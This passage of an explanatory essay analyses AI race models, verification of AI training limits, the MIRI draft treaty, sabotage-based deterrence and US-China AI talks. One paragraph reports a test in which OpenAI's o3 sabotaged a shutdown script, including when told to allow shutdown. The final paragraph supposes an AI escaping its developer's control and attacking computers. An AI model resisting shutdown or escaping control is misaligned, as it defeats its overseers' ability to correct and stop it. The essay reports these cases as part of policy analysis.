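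Both gain, but the rival now has a strong temptation to cheat. If it cut its safety to just under 0.7, it could win and expect about 0.7, compared with 0.5 under the agreement. The leader has no such temptation, because it is already winning safely. An agreement on precautions would therefore depend on monitoring whichever side is behind. If enmity is 1, the rival gets nothing with or without the agreement, so it has no reason to sign. Reducing enmity therefore gives the rival a reason to accept a treaty, as well as making an uncontrolled race safer.

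The model has other simplifications. The teams choose once, so nobody can punish a cheat in a later round. There are no inspectors, and a team cannot share its discoveries. All the teams have the same enmity and the same correct view of the danger, which leaves out the worry from 2011 that the most optimistic power would be the most likely to lead. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits and thought the simple version was enough for useful insights. That seems fair for the direction of the effects, but not for the percentages, since nobody knows how to measure enmity or safety on these scales.

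In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) built a model for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in which the race unfolds over time. They objected that earlier models, including the one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, were static and had a known endpoint. In Stafford and Trager's model, two rivals accumulate knowledge at an uncertain pace. Each advance brings some benefit and may harm both rivals. The first to develop "transformative" AI gains a large prize, and the other suffers a loss.

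The leader can offer to share some of its discoveries if the laggard does not pursue the most dangerous technology. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the agreement, so the leader has a continuing reason to honor it. Paying the laggard to stay out is harder to rely on. With ongoing payments, the leader has no reason to continue once it is far enough ahead, and the laggard can foresee this and refuses the deal. A single large payment at the start also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

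Stafford and Trager found that under some conditions the bargain can hold even when neither side can verify that the other is complying. The gap between the leader and the rival matters a great deal. When the everyday benefits of AI are low, a leader can persuade a rival to stay out if the rival is far enough behind. When those benefits are higher and the prize for coming first is large, the rival has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. In some cases the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

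Stafford and Trager's historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. They note that about 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so. They admit that alliances also contributed, and that some critics think civilian assistance has helped to spread weapons technology. That worry is more serious for AI, because a better training method might improve a medical system and a forbidden one equally, whereas a reactor is clearly different from a bomb. Stafford and Trager also leave open how states would measure the research they owe each other, though they suggest that the leader might hand over everything it had produced up to a certain date. The threat to start racing again is presumably much weaker if the leader is about to finish.

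### Companies as well as states

The teams in the 2013 model need not be governments. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Miller had already applied the argument to companies. He thought that each developer would take more risks as the number of developers grew, because each would reason that someone else might otherwise take the same risk first. Tomasik thought that a race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers, among whom compromise might be impossible. He also noted that governments might impose moratoria on private development once they recognised the problem.

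Companies as well as states are now racing to develop AI. There is probably less enmity between two companies than between two hostile powers, since the companies' owners would much rather lose business to a competitor than die in a catastrophe. By the formula, that should make them more careful. But several companies are near the front with small gaps between them, which should make them less careful. They also know a good deal about each other. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could plausibly say that AI developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would lead there. Developers can now test each other's released models, though not the ones kept for internal use.

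AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that on July 28 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace the development of automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

A company could also slow down on its own. If one of the leaders delayed its next AI system by six weeks to work on safety, dangerous capabilities might arrive hardly any later, because its competitors would still be working towards them. But the company's own system could be safer, and in the race model that would reduce the risk of disaster if the company still finished first. If a less careful competitor overtook it during the delay, the extra precautions would not reduce the risk.

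## Verification and international agreement since 2023

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong thought inspectors would have little to look for, because AI research needed only skilled people and computing hardware. The hardware has since become much easier to spot. Training one of the most capable systems now takes thousands of specialised chips running together in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence services could probably find any site with about 10,000 or more chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Few companies can make such chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines required.

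A treaty could start from an inventory of chips, much as nuclear treaties start from an inventory of nuclear material. There are also relatively few skilled people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only some hundreds of them are critical.

### The nuclear record

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how well nuclear inspections had worked. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure it and monitor the sites. Under several treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side declared its weapons and the other checked the declarations with satellites and visits. An international network of 300 sensor stations detects nuclear tests. Baker found that the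 strongest system of each kind had no known major failures and had detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record may slightly overstate how well the systems worked, since it cannot include violations that nobody discovered.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's early safeguards were weaker. They concentrated on the sites that states had declared, and inspectors repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly built a nuclear bomb despite inspections. Governments tightened the system afterwards, but they might not get the chance to correct a similar failure with AI.

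Baker concludes that states could reduce the main foreseeable problems of inspecting AI chips to a level they managed with nuclear weapons, but only if they prepare. They would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, so states would also need a limited system that they could extend quickly once the political will appeared.

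### Checking what the chips are doing

Besides counting chips, inspectors would need to distinguish training, which creates or changes a model, from inference, which runs a finished model. Scher and colleagues suggest measuring power, heat and network traffic. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow cables could run models for customers but would struggle to train a large one. Operators could also declare each job, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check the results.

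A modest number of such checks can be quite effective. Suppose 1% of the jobs in a data centre are prohibited and inspectors rerun 300 chosen at random. The chance that they pick no prohibited job is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If they do this every day for a week, the chance that they pick none all week is well below one in a million. But the calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete record of the jobs and can recognise a prohibited one, and it does not cover chips elsewhere.

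Chips with built-in, tamper-resistant monitoring might eventually make many inspection visits unnecessary. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand tampering by a capable state. Until then, inspectors would need physical access, and they might see much more than they need to verify compliance.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology. Ships have many uses, but a battleship does not look like a cargo ship, so governments could check compliance with the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 through ordinary intelligence. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors who visit the plant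 learn little about anything else.

Arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian forms are difficult to tell apart and the technology is in use almost everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone", and found that almost no technology in it had come under an agreement. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration later concluded that they could reveal too much about other military and civilian systems.

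Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and suggest that states try to regulate behaviour instead. Their prediction seems right for a treaty on military AI. But a limit on the size of training runs would apply to military and civilian models alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Inspectors could still learn secrets, since the same data centre may be used for commercial, military and intelligence work. States would also have to give up some civilian systems along with the military ones.

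The August 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, and accepts the loss of secrecy this would bring. The inspectors would have access to internal messages, code and computing logs, most of which the companies already keep. The commentary argues that secrets leak anyway, through hackers and employees who change jobs. That may well be true of training methods, but the argument is less convincing for military work on the same chips. A government that tolerates some theft may also still refuse to admit foreign inspectors.

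### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, which published Shulman's paper under its old name. In November 2025 they released a full draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition of countries that join, and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council.

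The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The times below assume 16 H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Anyone with a more powerful cluster would have to keep it at a declared and monitored site.

| Operations in the training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; only listed techniques allowed | A week to two years |
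| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than two years |

The upper limit would prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models but could not give them more than 10²³ operations of further training.

Owners of 16 chips pose little danger under these rules. Medium-sized secret sites are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether states could find a site with 1,000 chips, and think it might be quite difficult to find one with fewer than 100. At the speed assumed in the table, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the upper limit in about 12 days, and 100 chips in about four months. A run a hundred times larger would take the 1,000 chips more than three years. So a secret site could easily break the rules, but it could not quickly train something far more powerful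 unless training methods improved.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have historically cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that once took 16 chips two years would take them nine days after four years of progress, because it would need 81 times fewer operations. The coalition could lower the limit on unmonitored clusters to compensate, but within two years the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to fewer than two.

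For this reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient chips and kinds of AI other than machine learning. A technical body would decide what to ban and what to permit under supervision. Inspectors could interview scientists and track where former AI researchers work, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. The research restrictions are probably the weakest part of the plan. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a new approach, and McGinnis's objection that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be dangerous still applies.

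The draft also becomes less adequate the longer states wait. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because, in August 2025, they did not think existing models could clearly do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. If finished models can do much of AI research, inspectors have to monitor what people use them for, which is harder than monitoring training. A year later, the AI Frontiers commentary already gave priority to restricting such research, for example by limiting how long AI systems may work without supervision.

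A government that suspects a violation can demand an explanation within five days and request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agrees, the suspected state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, which makes the procedure weakest against the two countries most likely to be ahead in AI. A refusal would be suspicious, though, and each country would still have its own intelligence services.

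Penalties would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any party could use cyberattacks or military force to disable the hardware, and the Council would review the action afterwards. The parties would promise not to retaliate against such action if it was measured, but a nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep that promise while a rival is bombing its data centres. A state could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

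### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on a similar threat but don't require a treaty. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would first use espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's data or weights during training, and would resort to the open cyberattacks and physical strikes that Delaney examined only if those failed. A state could put its data centre underground, but construction would take three to five times as long, and the centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

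Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already restrains the great powers, or soon will, without lengthy negotiations. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of secret work. The MIRI draft provides for inspections and ultimately force, so the objection about secret work applies less to it. Governments would still have to agree to give up capabilities their armed forces want.

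In practice, deterrence and a treaty seem to depend on each other. A numerical limit on training would provide the clear line that Delaney found missing from deterrence, and inspections would help rivals avoid attacking a data centre that only serves customers. A treaty needs a penalty that a superpower would fear, and sabotage may be the only one available. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want more transparency, and they mention software inspectors that report only on compliance as a speculative possibility.

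Falling hardware requirements are a problem for both plans. If a small cluster is enough to build a dangerous system, saboteurs will have as much trouble finding it as inspectors will. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but the agreement in the MIRI draft may have to stay in force that long.

### The case for denying China the technology

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any agreement. They argue that the American legal system would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that China ignored it. They also argue that a general slowdown would help China catch up, because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips. As historical examples, they cite the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance and Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles,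 which other governments knew about and did not punish.

Distrust of China is a reason to insist on inspections, and in Baker's review the strongest verification systems detected the known attempts to cheat. The Treaty of Versailles is a more troubling example, because inspectors detected violations and governments failed to act on them. An AI treaty would need governments willing to act on what their inspectors found.

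Dodge and Hochberg also say, in a section they credit largely to the AI model Claude, that inspectors of AI would have nothing to count. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with no visible change in the inventory. This is a good objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but not to one that limits training. It also fits poorly with their own policy of denying China chips, manufacturing equipment and cloud computing. To enforce that policy, American officials would have to know where the chips are and who is using them, which is much of what a treaty's inspectors would want to know. At present the officials evidently do not know enough, since Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services.

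Denial would gain perhaps five to ten years, according to estimates Dodge and Hochberg cite, but it would not prevent an accident in an American laboratory. They describe a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. They still recommend going as fast as possible. That makes sense if a Chinese victory would be about as bad as a disaster, which is the high-enmity case in the race model.

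Their point about who would gain from a treaty is harder to answer. In the 2026 conference version of the MIRI paper, Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead in AI under their proposed agreement. They think the danger justifies this, but an American government might disagree.

### Warning without a limit

A less ambitious agreement might be easier to reach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers one under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring, but could train whatever they liked. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access if the two did not match. Each country would be less likely to surprise the other.

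An agreement might still fail over inspections. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The two countries had other differences as well, but the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive checks.

Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, and thinks technical progress could make it worse. A state that fears spying will restrict the data it provides. Its rival will then be less certain of compliance and will ask for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better software for analysing the data makes cheating easier to detect, but also makes it easier to work out a laboratory's schedule or a country's reserves of computing power. Daley would like monitoring systems that reveal as little as possible beyond whether a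 state is complying, and that let the inspected state check what the other side has collected. Daley considers it still conjecture that anyone can build such a system to withstand a hostile government.

The bargain's obvious weakness is that a warning does not stop a dangerous training run. If China learned that an American company was about to begin one, it could protest, speed up its own work or attempt sabotage. Daley also accepts that a state expecting a lasting, decisive lead would have no reason to join. The best reply is probably Baker's point about nuclear inspections, that strong systems grow out of weak ones. Declarations and chip inventories would be useful for a later limit on training. But scientists spent two decades developing verification methods for the nuclear test ban, and Daley does not think there is that much time for AI.

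### What the United States and China have agreed

Governments have so far committed to less than Daley's bargain. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the U.S. and China each published a statement committing them to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a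 new AI safety channel* (2026).

Neither of the AI commitments limits training or gives anyone a right to inspect. Xi and Trump also seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. The summit produced few breakthroughs, according to the same report, though the two presidents confirmed they would meet twice more before the end of the year.

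Scher and colleagues include hotlines between the American and Chinese governments among the measures that states could take immediately, long before a full treaty. Hotlines could be useful even if no treaty follows. If an AI system escaped its developer's control in one country and attacked computers in the other, the victims might think the other government had attacked them deliberately, and the two governments would need to clear up the misunderstanding quickly.
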